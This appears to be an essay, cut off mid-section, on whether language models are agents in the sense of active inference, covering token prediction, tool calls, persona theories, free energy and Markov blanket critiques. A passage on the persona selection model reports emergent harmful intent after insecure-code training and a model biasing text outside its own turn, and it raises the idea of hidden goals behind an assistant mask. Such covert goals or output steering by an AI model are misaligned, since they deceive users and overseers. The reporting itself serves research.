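# Active inference, Markov blankets and sensorimotor grounding as tests of language model agency

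## Language models, characters and the question of agency

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience and cognitive science. Its proponents hold that a living thing has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses, and that it constantly works to keep its sensations close to what the model predicts. It can revise the model, which is perception and learning, or act to make the prediction come true. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat. Proponents call an expectation that works as a goal in this way a prior preference. In the full theory, perception and action both lower a single quantity, free energy, and an agent is a system with a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, across which it senses and acts.

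Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn by prediction. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether that makes them anything like agents in the theory's sense. Some regard them as passive because they learned from text that other people wrote. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) replies that the difference between language models and such agents is mostly one of degree, and may shrink as models' outputs feed back into their inputs. The dispute is about whether a language model has the right kind of boundary, whether it acts to fulfil its own predictions, and whether its knowledge rests on sensing and acting or only on written records of what others sensed and did.

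All three tests depend on what is being tested, and with language models there are several candidates. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the earlier tokens, P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", for which the most probable next token might be "be".

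Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, follow one input through GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones. The words "Elephants don't play" become five tokens. The network turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 blocks of calculation, which relate the tokens to one another and transform them. It then gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. It adds the chosen token, which is likely to be "chess", to the end of the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text until it picks a special end token or the text reaches its maximum length.

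Each token the network produces becomes part of its next input. Barandiaran and Almendros regard this as an essential feature, because the growing text is the only thing that carries over from one step to the next. A chatbot asked to think of a secret number has nowhere to keep it except in text that the user does not see. They compare its situation to that of the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

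The context window is the text a model can draw on at any one moment, and its size is limited. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The window includes the response the model is producing. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and current models can hold far more.

### Training

The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers show the network passages from an enormous collection of text (about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3) and compare the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the next token was "chess" and the network gave it a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then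 works backwards through the network and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Active inference uses a quantity of the same form, called surprise, which is the negative log probability of an observation under a generative model.

During pretraining, the network's guesses never enter the text it receives. Whatever it predicts after "Elephants don't play", the next passage is the one a person wrote, so a bad guess changes only the weights.

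Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests with good answers. People then rank several of its responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers also have the model generate many attempts and reward the better ones. At this stage the model's output does have consequences for it, because its attempts determine how its weights change.

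A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a conversation does not change them. A company may later use a record of the conversation to train a new version.

### Tool calls

A network that outputs text cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It can do these things through a tool call, which is text from the model that other software executes before returning the result to the model as new input. *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

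Suppose a user asks a language model why a program crashes. The model's input contains the user's message and a list of available tools, with a description of what each accepts. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as one that runs shell commands, and includes the command to run. Its turn then ends. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the command, and sends the model a new input containing the original messages, the request and the command's output. The model may then request another tool, and the loop repeats until it produces a response without a request or something else stops it. In Anthropic's format, the tool's result arrives inside a user message, the same type of message that carries what a person types.

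Anthropic's guide includes tools for editing files, keeping notes, searching the web and operating a browser or a whole desktop. Some run on Anthropic's servers, where one question can trigger a series of searches before the user gets a reply. Anthropic trained its models on thousands of successful runs with some of these tools, rather than only adding tools to a finished text predictor.

"Agent" is now the industry's usual word for a language model together with tools and supporting software, and these systems now do substantial work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this work by how long it would take a human expert. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on a set of tasks and then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. Early in 2026 a METR researcher reported in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*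 that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a person around five hours. Newer models have since exceeded that figure. These results don't settle whether an "agent" in the industry's sense is also one in the sense of active inference, but they make the question harder to dismiss.

### Simulators and characters

A common view among AI researchers is that the network behind a chatbot simulates a character. When the chatbot writes "I'd be glad to help", the gladness, if there is any, belongs to that character. The usual starting point for this view is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who goes by janus. *Simulators* compares a trained network to the laws of physics and the text it generates to the things that happen under those laws. The laws of physics govern how a student's pen moves during an exam, but we attribute wrong answers to the student.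 In the same way, janus argues, the goals and beliefs expressed in generated text are properties of the simulated figures, which janus calls simulacra, and not of the network that simulates them.

There are decent reasons to distinguish the network from the characters it simulates. The same network can write a smuggler's plans or a customs officer's. It can simulate several characters with conflicting aims in one scene, and drop them all when the scene changes. janus concludes that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goals at all, and that "Is GPT an agent?" is two questions, one about the simulator (the network) and one about the simulacra (the characters).

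The essay also considers the rival idea that the network is an agent whose goal is to predict text well. One would expect such an agent to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, which is close to what active inference would lead one to look for. janus sees no reason to expect this, because nobody samples the network's output during pretraining, so the network has no chance to form preferences about the effects of that output. The argument is good for base models. It does not apply unchanged to models trained on reward, because their outputs do have effects during training, though developers reward good answers rather than predictable text.

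*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a newer version of this view that deals directly with assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of personas and that posttraining selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of the evidence is that models trained to write insecure code also start to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if each training example teaches the network what sort of character would respond that way, since someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, so that writing it is no sign of malice, the broader change does not appear.

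Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how much of a language model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network may have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it may resemble an operating system, running the character without having goals of its own. In between, posttraining might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to pursue a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

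In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability puzzle if it lands heads or with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the outcome, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, the model still favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each side about even odds. Posttraining had therefore introduced a preference into text outside the Assistant's turn. The network itself may have acquired a preference, or the Assistant character may be influencing what the model writes for the user, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

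### Four candidates for the agent

At least four things might be the "it" in a question about agency:

- the weights, a file of numbers that is the same in every conversation;
- one running process, a copy of the network at work on particular hardware, computing the next tokens of a particular text;
- the character, the persona whose words and choices appear in that text;
- the whole system, meaning the network, the text so far, the surrounding software and the tools.

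Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking what a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers answers that it is a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) recounts how Chalmers reaches this answer by eliminating the alternatives. He rejects the weights because numbers alone don't compute anything. He rejects a particular piece of hardware because providers spread each chat over several processors and move it around without the user noticing. He also rejects a "virtual instance" of one model, run on different hardware over time, because a provider can swap the model mid-conversation and the interlocutor seems to survive.

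Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same engineering facts. Because ten exchanges in a conversation might run in ten different data centres, connected only by a transcript, he concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, object that Birch is looking for the character inside the network. They locate it in the conversation between user and model, where it can persist however many machines are involved. They think the character plausibly has beliefs and desires, because attributing these to it is the only efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. This inference depends on the premise that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a mind, which they take from Daniel Dennett and do not try to prove.

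In the example of the crashing program, whether "the model" sensed the results of its own action depends on which candidate is meant. Fixing the bug leaves the weights unchanged. The process that requested the first command may have finished before the output came back, and another machine may have read that output. The character said it would find the fault and kept at it through a dozen steps. The whole system changed the file on the disk. The answer is therefore no for the weights, doubtful for any single process, and at least partly yes for the system.

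Some published disagreements about language model agency may arise because writers are assessing different systems or feedback loops. Millière and Buckner report that Leonard Dung rates language models low on autonomy and on power to affect the world, because they act only when prompted and have no body. They also describe Patrick Butlin's test, which counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs to reach a goal several steps away, and they think many models with added memory and tools arguably pass it. These verdicts are compatible if the first is mainly about the network and the second is about the system around it. Likewise, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the loop from action back to perception was mostly still open, they chiefly meant the slow loop through the weights, in which a model's outputs reach its successor's training data. A tool call takes seconds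 to close a different loop, which runs through the context window.

The four questions are not wholly independent. A character can have goals that the network lacks, but it cannot know what the network never learned, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C cannot write a reliable chemist. The third question, about where knowledge comes from, is therefore harder to avoid by discussing the character instead of the network. If text alone gave the weights no proper grasp of sensing and acting, every character they produce starts with the same gap and would have to fill it from what its tools return.

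## How active inference turns prediction into action

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the main developer of active inference. The theory must explain how a system that predicts its sensations comes to act on the world. It starts with a score for how well a belief accounts for an observation.

### Free energy

Imagine a lizard that can feel whether it is warm or cold but can't directly tell whether it is in the sun or the shade. It has a generative model of how sun and shade produce warmth and cold, and a current belief about where it is. Free energy, written F, is high when the belief and the model account badly for what the lizard feels. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, give two equivalent formulas:

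F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

- o is the observation, here feeling warm or cold.
- s is the hidden state behind it, here being in the sun or the shade.
- p is the generative model. The joint probability p(o,s) is the probability of the state, p(s), times the probability of the observation in that state, p(o|s).
- q(s) is the lizard's current belief, a probability for each state.
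- E_q is an average over the states, weighted by that belief, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- p(s|o) is the belief that a perfect reasoner with the same model would reach after the observation, using Bayes' rule.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current belief is from that ideal one. It is zero when they match and never negative.
- −ln p(o) is surprise, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

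Since the KL term can't be negative, F is never less than surprise. To calculate surprise directly, a system would have to add up the probability of its observation over every state that might have caused it, and in realistic cases there are far too many states. It can instead calculate F from its own belief and model, and lower F a little at a time.

### The cold lizard

Suppose the lizard expects to be in the sun with probability 0.9 and in the shade with probability 0.1. It feels cold with probability 0.1 in the sun and 0.9 in the shade. So the probability of feeling cold under its model is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the surprise of feeling cold is −ln 0.18, or 1.71 nats.

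Now the lizard feels cold but has not yet revised its belief, so it is still 90% confident that it is in the sun. The joint probability of cold and sun is 0.09, and so is that of cold and shade, so F is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.09) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.09) = 2.08. Because the two joint probabilities are equal, the ideal belief is fifty-fifty. If the lizard adopts it, F drops to 1.71. If it then moves and feels warm, F can fall to 0.20.

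| Situation | Belief that it is in the sun | KL term | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold, belief not yet revised | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| Feels cold, belief revised | 0.50 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Has moved, feels warm, belief revised | 0.99 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Perception lowered F by 0.37, the most it could. While the lizard feels cold, its surprise stays at 1.71 whatever it believes, so a better belief only brings F closer to that value. Moving replaced the observation with a less surprising one. The lizard still had to update its belief afterwards, because if it felt warm but kept its fifty-fifty belief, its F would be 1.71 again.

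### Why act at all?

The lizard could also bring F down to 0.20 by changing its model. If it came to expect the shade with probability 0.9, feeling cold would have a probability of 0.82 and a surprise of 0.20, without the lizard moving. Pretraining a language model also lowers surprise by changing the model.

A lizard can satisfy the formula equally well by basking or by getting used to the cold. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises the same puzzle about thirst. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by finding water or by predicting instead that they won't drink, and the second is often easier.

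According to the theory, some expectations, called prior preferences, resist revision. The lizard's 0.9 must be one of them to make the animal move. Sun and Firestone doubt that any expectation is rigid enough. People on hunger strike or a religious fast seem to revise the expectation that they will eat when hungry. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that rigidity comes in degrees. Each prediction has a precision, roughly the confidence behind it, and a precise prediction about the body's own movements triggers the movement. Evolution makes predictions about things like blood sugar highly precise from birth, but a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily become more precise still.

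That mechanism is coherent, but it needs some way of measuring precision other than observing which prediction prevails. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates a further difficulty with the example of reaching for a pizza. To reach efficiently, a person has to keep track of both where their hand is and where they want it to be. The lizard used a single number, 0.9, as both its initial guess about where it was and its goal, but an animal that plans needs to represent the two separately.

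### Scoring plans

Active inference handles planning with a second quantity, expected free energy, usually written G. F scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. G scores a plan by the observations it would probably bring, and the agent favours plans with a low G. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, separate two distributions that older papers tended to run together: a forecast of what will happen under a plan, and a target, which holds the prior preferences. One common formula is

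G(a) = −E[ln T(o)] − E[KL[f(s|o,a) || f(s|a)]]

Here a is the plan, f is the forecast, T(o) is the probability of observation o under the target, and E is an average over the forecast observations. The goal-seeking part, −E[ln T(o)], is large when the plan would probably lead to observations that the agent doesn't prefer. The other part is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs. It has a minus sign, so a plan scores better if the agent expects to learn more from it.

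Just after feeling cold, the lizard thinks sun and shade equally likely. It wants to be in the sun 90% of the time, which means it wants to feel warm 82% of the time. If it stays put, it is as likely to feel cold next as warm, so the goal-seeking part is 0.96. Its next sensation should also reduce its uncertainty about where it is, by an expected 0.37, and subtracting this gives a G of 0.59. If it walks to a rock that it knows is sunny, the goal-seeking part is 0.35 and it has nothing to learn about where it is, so G is also 0.35. The lizard chooses the rock because the rock has the lower G. A lizard with no preference between warm and cold would score 0.33 for staying and 0.69 for the rock, so it would stay to gain the information.

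Fuller versions also reward a plan for what the agent would learn from it about the rules of the world, such as which actions lead where. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls this term "novelty" and points out that the standard method scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't represent a plan such as "go to the rock, and if it's shaded try the wall."

There are several competing formulations of G, and they don't always agree. Champion and colleagues analyse four. One of the others adds "risk over states" to "ambiguity". Risk over states is the divergence between the states a plan is likely to lead to and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state. By that formula the lizard scores 0.84 for staying and 0.43 for walking, so walking to the rock is still the better plan. But the difference between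 the formulas' scores varies from plan to plan, and Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents using different formulas would behave differently.

They also find that, so far, no single definition of G both has a justification and yields all four formulas. Defining G as risk over states plus ambiguity can be justified by deriving it from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states, but only two of the four formulas follow from this definition. Defining G as risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, including the information-gain version above, provided that states produce observations in the same way in the forecast and the target. Nobody has rigorously justified this second definition.

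The proviso can also require impossible probabilities. In one of their examples, an agent senses which of two states it is in with 60% reliability and wants one observation 80% of the time. The matching preferences over states are 2 and −1. Similarly, if our lizard wanted to feel warm 99% of the time, it would have to be in the sun 111% of the time. Agents that use only one kind of preference still work well, but the problem undermines claims that all the formulas are one quantity in different notation.

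### The principle and the design

Much confusion comes from using the same vocabulary for the free energy principle, which is a way of describing systems that persist, and active inference, which, as engineers use the term, is a design for building agents.

In an interview, *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), Friston says that the free energy principle is not a theory and compares it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the paths of moving objects. The free energy principle applies to anything that keeps returning to certain characteristic states for as long as it exists. Given that an animal exists and stays within its usual range of temperatures, Friston argues, one can describe its behaviour as minimising free energy. This reverses the explanation biologists might give, that the animal seeks warmth in order to survive.

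On this description, the system behaves *as if* it were making inferences. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston takes the phrase to mean a mathematical equivalence that is exact at a suitable scale. He compares it to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. A system can therefore have a generative model in this sense without storing one anywhere an engineer could find it. In *A Neuroscientist’s Theory of Everything*, an interview in Nautilus, Friston gives the example of a thermostat. If it could have beliefs, it would expect a temperature of 22°C, find any other temperature surprising, and act to remove the surprise.

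The designer of an active inference agent has to specify its model explicitly. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) lists the parts: the possible states, observations and actions, a table of how likely each observation is in each state, a table of how each action changes the state, and a distribution of preferences. At every step, the agent infers its state from what it observes, scores the available plans, and takes the action best supported by the highest-scoring plans. It occasionally updates its tables from experience.

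Torresan and colleagues tested four such agents in a small grid world. They varied the strength of an agent's preference for its goal and whether the agent also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the world. All four ran the same kind of algorithm and differed in the preferences that the researchers had written in. Torresan and colleagues note that the field had given hardly any attention to how to choose those preferences.

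If the principle covers thermostats, showing that it also covers a language model wouldn't tell us much about whether the model is an agent. The design gives us a harder test, because we can check whether the system makes forecasts that depend on its own actions, has preferences that resist revision, and decides what to do by comparing the two.

### The dark room

If an agent acts to minimise surprise, it should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in one. Animals don't do this, and hunger alone doesn't explain why. The philosopher Colin Klein, quoted by Sun and Firestone, predicts that in such a room "I will get more and more hungry, and then die," so getting hungry there would not be a surprise.

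*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark-room objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. A dark room offers little variety, but a creature that expects light, food and company will find it very surprising.

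If one lizard lives in permanent sun and an identical one in permanent shade, each has its most common sensation nine times out of ten, so their sensations are equally varied. But if neither changes its model, the average surprise is 0.35 nats in the sun and 1.56 in the shade. A species with the opposite expectations would be less surprised in the shade, and Friston points out that some animals did evolve to live in caves.

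This answers the objection as stated, because minimising surprise doesn't mean minimising stimulation. The answer therefore depends entirely on what the agent expects. Thornton presses this point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another isn't surprised and does nothing. A third, which favours texture, wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The last works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. All four behaviours are consistent with minimising surprise, so the principle alone doesn't predict which one a robot will show. Clark replies that selection would favour robots whose probabilities suited their job, but adds that somebody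 has to specify the job and the period over which to average. Friston thinks the job is to minimise free energy over time.

Sun and Firestone turn Thornton's complaint into a dilemma about the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. If the claim is about real predictions in people's heads, it may well be false. If it isn't, it is trivial, because one could also explain dancing by a prediction that one won't keep still. They compare such explanations to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement, used this broadly, no longer explained anything.

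Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent which minimises expected free energy over the long run will leave the room to learn about the world, even if this means more surprise for a while. They think the information-seeking term arises naturally from the mathematics. The analysis by Champion and colleagues weakens this claim, because the definition that yields the information-gain formula is the one without a rigorous justification. An engineer can still use the formula to build a curious agent, but it is harder to attribute the agent's curiosity to minimising free energy.

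A rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that the room meets every bodily need. Most people would still leave. Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that people also have "optimistic" predictions about friends and hikes. But an optimistic prediction is a prediction of what one wants, so Sun and Firestone suspect that this reply reintroduces desire under another name.

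The critics' best counterexample is a pessimistic prediction, and I think it is a serious problem for any version of active inference in which predictions fulfil themselves. Someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If action worked by making predictions come true, the expectation should have led them to drink too much instead.

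Expected free energy handles this quite well because it separates the forecast from the target. The forecast is that the person will overdrink if they take a full wallet, the target is a sober evening, and taking less cash narrows the gap between them. The drawback is that the agent now has one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants, which looks a lot like having separate beliefs and desires. Proponents have often presented merging those two as one of the theory's main attractions, and Van de Cruys and colleagues still deny any essential difference between them. Champion and colleagues even say that prior preferences are not part of the generative model at all, while *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) still describes them as encoded in it.

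### Is the theory testable?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology". This criticism is weaker than it sounds, as Byrnes recognizes, because every proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense, and some are extremely useful. Friston had already conceded in 2012 that the argument contained a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Seth and colleagues also call the principle a framework rather than a testable hypothesis, and say its value lies in the testable models people derive from it.

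Byrnes thinks the principle doesn't help anyone understand anything. People who think of a thermostat as an ordinary feedback device can quickly work out what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats share a heater that comes on only when both call for it. Byrnes bets that people will struggle with these cases if they instead think of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. Similarly, he would say that a lizard moves between warm and cold spots because it is rewarded for getting warmer when it is cold, and he thinks nothing is gained by adding that it implicitly predicts a steady body temperature.

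Two of his other complaints matter more for language models. He objects to using "prediction" for what both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer do. The computer produces a signal designed to match a later event, while the thermostat only keeps the temperature steady. A language model in pretraining is like the weather computer. It predicts explicitly and very well, but that alone is no reason to think it acts to make anything come true.

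Byrnes also argues that revising a prediction and acting on the world are different problems, even if one equation covers both. A system can observe the right answer after a wrong prediction, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked. Language model training is divided in the same way, into pretraining and later training on reward. One can still write a single objective for both, but a system could be excellent at predicting without ever having learned to act.

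It is also hard to test the design by behaviour alone. Torresan and colleagues note that one can treat reward as another observation, and researchers often do this by making high reward the observation the agent prefers. A reward-seeking lizard and a lizard with prior preferences could then take the same path to the rock. Klein makes a related point in a reply to the dark-room debate, arguing that a theory of motivation can fit everything people do and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

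Claims about mechanism are easier to test. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, built an active inference model of a task in which monkeys steered a cursor through a maze. Earlier recordings had shown that, before the monkeys moved, separate groups of neurons represented the first, second and third moves simultaneously. The simulated neurons did the same, and activity for the first move rose fastest. The model was given a separate pool of neurons for each step, so the simultaneous coding was partly built in, and the findings it reproduced were already known. But the order in which the activity rose came from the inference process, and the model also predicts how uncertainty should affect planning. New recordings could contradict that prediction, which would count against this account of the frontal cortex but not against the free energy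 principle.

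## Markov blankets as the boundary of an agent

In the examples so far, the boundary between the lizard and its surroundings was given in advance. The free energy principle is meant to supply that boundary. Friston argues that anything with a certain kind of statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, will look as if it is inferring what lies beyond it. If he is right, a natural first question about a language model is whether it has a Markov blanket. How much we could conclude from the answer depends on what a blanket is and whether Friston's argument works.

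### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, leaves the rest of the network with no further information about it. The blanket contains the variable's parents (those with arrows into it), its children (those its arrows lead to) and its children's other parents.

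Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues illustrate Markov blankets in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a doctor testing a patient's knee reflex. The doctor's intention leads to a hammer blow, and the patient's intention can lead to a command from the brain. Either the blow or the command can make neurons in the spine fire, which moves the leg. Somebody kicking the leg would also move it. The blanket of the spinal neurons is therefore the blow, the command, the leg movement and the kick. Once those four are known, the doctor's intention gives no further information about the neurons. The kick belongs in the blanket because it could also explain the movement, so knowing that somebody kicked the leg makes its movement weaker evidence that the neurons fired.

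Blankets of this kind reduce computation, because a program estimating one variable in a network of thousands needs only the handful in that variable's blanket.

### Four kinds of state

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, applied Markov blankets to physical things. In his account, internal states belong to the thing and external states to its surroundings. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Friston's main example is a living cell.

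| States | In a cell | Can respond directly to |
|---|---|---|
| External | The surrounding fluid | The outside and the blanket |
| Sensory | The surface of the membrane | The outside and the blanket |
| Active | Protein filaments under the membrane | The inside and the blanket |
| Internal | The chemistry inside | The inside and the blanket |

The blanket itself is a claim about probabilities:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) · p(external | blanket)

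Once the state of the blanket is known, the probability of any combination of internal and external states is the product of their separate probabilities, so an observer can learn nothing further about one side from the other.

Suppose the fluid around a cell is rich in sugar half the time. A receptor in the membrane is active with probability 0.9 when sugar is plentiful and 0.1 when it is scarce. An enzyme inside the cell is on with probability 0.8 when the receptor is active and 0.2 when it isn't. The enzyme depends on the sugar, since it is on 74% of the time in rich fluid and 26% of the time in poor fluid. But when the receptor is active, the enzyme is on 80% of the time, sugar is plentiful 90% of the time, and both hold 72% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.9. Measuring the sugar doesn't help predict the enzyme if the receptor's state is already known.

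*Multiscale integration* (2019) calls a blanket an "existential boundary", because a cell that stops maintaining its membrane dissolves into its surroundings. Friston thinks a candle flame can't have a blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

### From persisting to inferring

Friston offers a "heuristic proof" that a persisting thing with a blanket will appear to make inferences. It goes roughly as follows.

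1. A cell that persists keeps returning to the same sorts of states. Over a long enough time, each combination of internal, blanket and external states takes up a stable share of the total, and one can treat that share as its probability, p(x).

2. Random disturbances constantly push the cell towards rarer combinations. If the shares are to stay stable, the system's own dynamics must push back towards common ones, which have low surprise. In symbols, the average motion is f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is surprise and ∇ℑ is the direction in which it rises fastest. Γ reflects the strength of the disturbances and gives the part of the motion that heads towards lower surprise. Q gives the "solenoidal" part, which circles without changing the surprise. Friston compares the two together to walking up a winding mountain path.

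3. The inside of the cell can't respond directly to the outside, yet which combinations are common depends partly on what is outside. The internal and active states must therefore move in a way that suits external conditions on average, with each possible condition weighted by its probability given the blanket and the inside.

4. Those weights are the belief that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would form about the outside from the same evidence. Friston lets each internal state stand for a belief q about the external states, and argues that the internal and active states then move so as to lower a free energy.

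5. By lowering this upper limit on surprise, the active states will appear to keep the cell within its usual range and so to preserve its structure.

The free energy in the fourth step is

F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + KL[q(ψ | λ) || p(ψ | s, a, λ)]

where s, a, λ and ψ are the sensory, active, internal and external states. It has the same form as the lizard's F, and the inference is again only "as if".

In the 2013 version, the internal state at a given moment encoded the belief. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) instead uses the average internal state for a given state of the blanket. In the sugar example, when the receptor is active, the enzyme is on 80% of the time and the probability of plentiful sugar is 0.9. When the receptor is inactive, the figures are 20% and 0.1. Each average enzyme level corresponds to one probability of plentiful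 sugar, so an observer can read the average as encoding that probability. When the receptor switches, the average shifts as if the cell had updated a belief. Friston and colleagues accept that the inference appears only on average, and compare this with the way neuroscientists average many recorded responses to a stimulus.

### Does the mathematics work?

The restatement was a response to criticism. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) divides the 2013 argument into six steps and concludes that three of them fail.

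Part of the trouble is that work on the principle had used "Markov blanket" for two kinds of boundary, one in which inside and outside never act directly on each other and one defined by the statistical independence in the formula above. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one of each kind. Each variable tends to return to zero, receives random disturbances, and responds only to the variables that the table allows. The internal and external variables never act directly on each other, but even when the sensory and active variables are known, a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them. Statistical independence would require a correlation of zero.

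The two sides of a boundary can remain correlated even given its present state, because that state doesn't record its past. If a sensory state influenced both sides a moment ago, its effects on them remain related after the sensory state has changed. Similarly, two people who read yesterday's newspaper may share opinions that today's newspaper doesn't explain. In Pearl's networks, one can identify a blanket from the arrows alone because there are no loops, but this doesn't work in a system with feedback.

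Biehl and colleagues also show that the fourth step is false as stated. For some systems with a blanket, no assignment of beliefs to internal states makes the internal and active states move so as to lower F. Where such an assignment exists, the assigned belief can be arbitrarily far from the ideal one, so the internal states need not have solved any inference problem.

In the published version of their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) call the observations interesting and some of them correct, but deny that any refutes the principle. They agree that the two conditions are independent. They say that the principle applies only where both hold and that the early papers didn't make this explicit. They also describe a form of the dynamics that satisfies both conditions, in which Q does not couple the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones.

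They answer that the size of the gap between the assigned belief and the ideal one doesn't matter. If F exceeds surprise by the same amount everywhere, the two have the same slope, so a system that descends one also descends the other. That is correct, but the 2020 version states that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

The reply saves the argument by narrowing it. In 2013, Friston called blankets almost inevitable wherever things interact at short range. In the later version, a blanket is a further condition that a system with a boundary might not meet.

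The version based on averages also has a problem. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to it, but they question whether the *inside* of the cell still holds the belief. The average enzyme level is calculated from the receptor's state, so it can't carry more information about the sugar than the receptor does. The actual enzyme carries less, because sugar is 90% likely to be plentiful when the receptor is active but only 74% likely when the enzyme is on. If anything in this cell encodes a belief about sugar, the receptor is a better candidate than the enzyme.

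### How rare are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for blankets in about the simplest systems that could have them, in which effects are proportional to their causes and all the couplings are weak. To a second-order approximation, the dependence that gets past the boundary is

H_yx = −(1/4ς²)(C_ys C_xsᵀ + C_ya C_xaᵀ)

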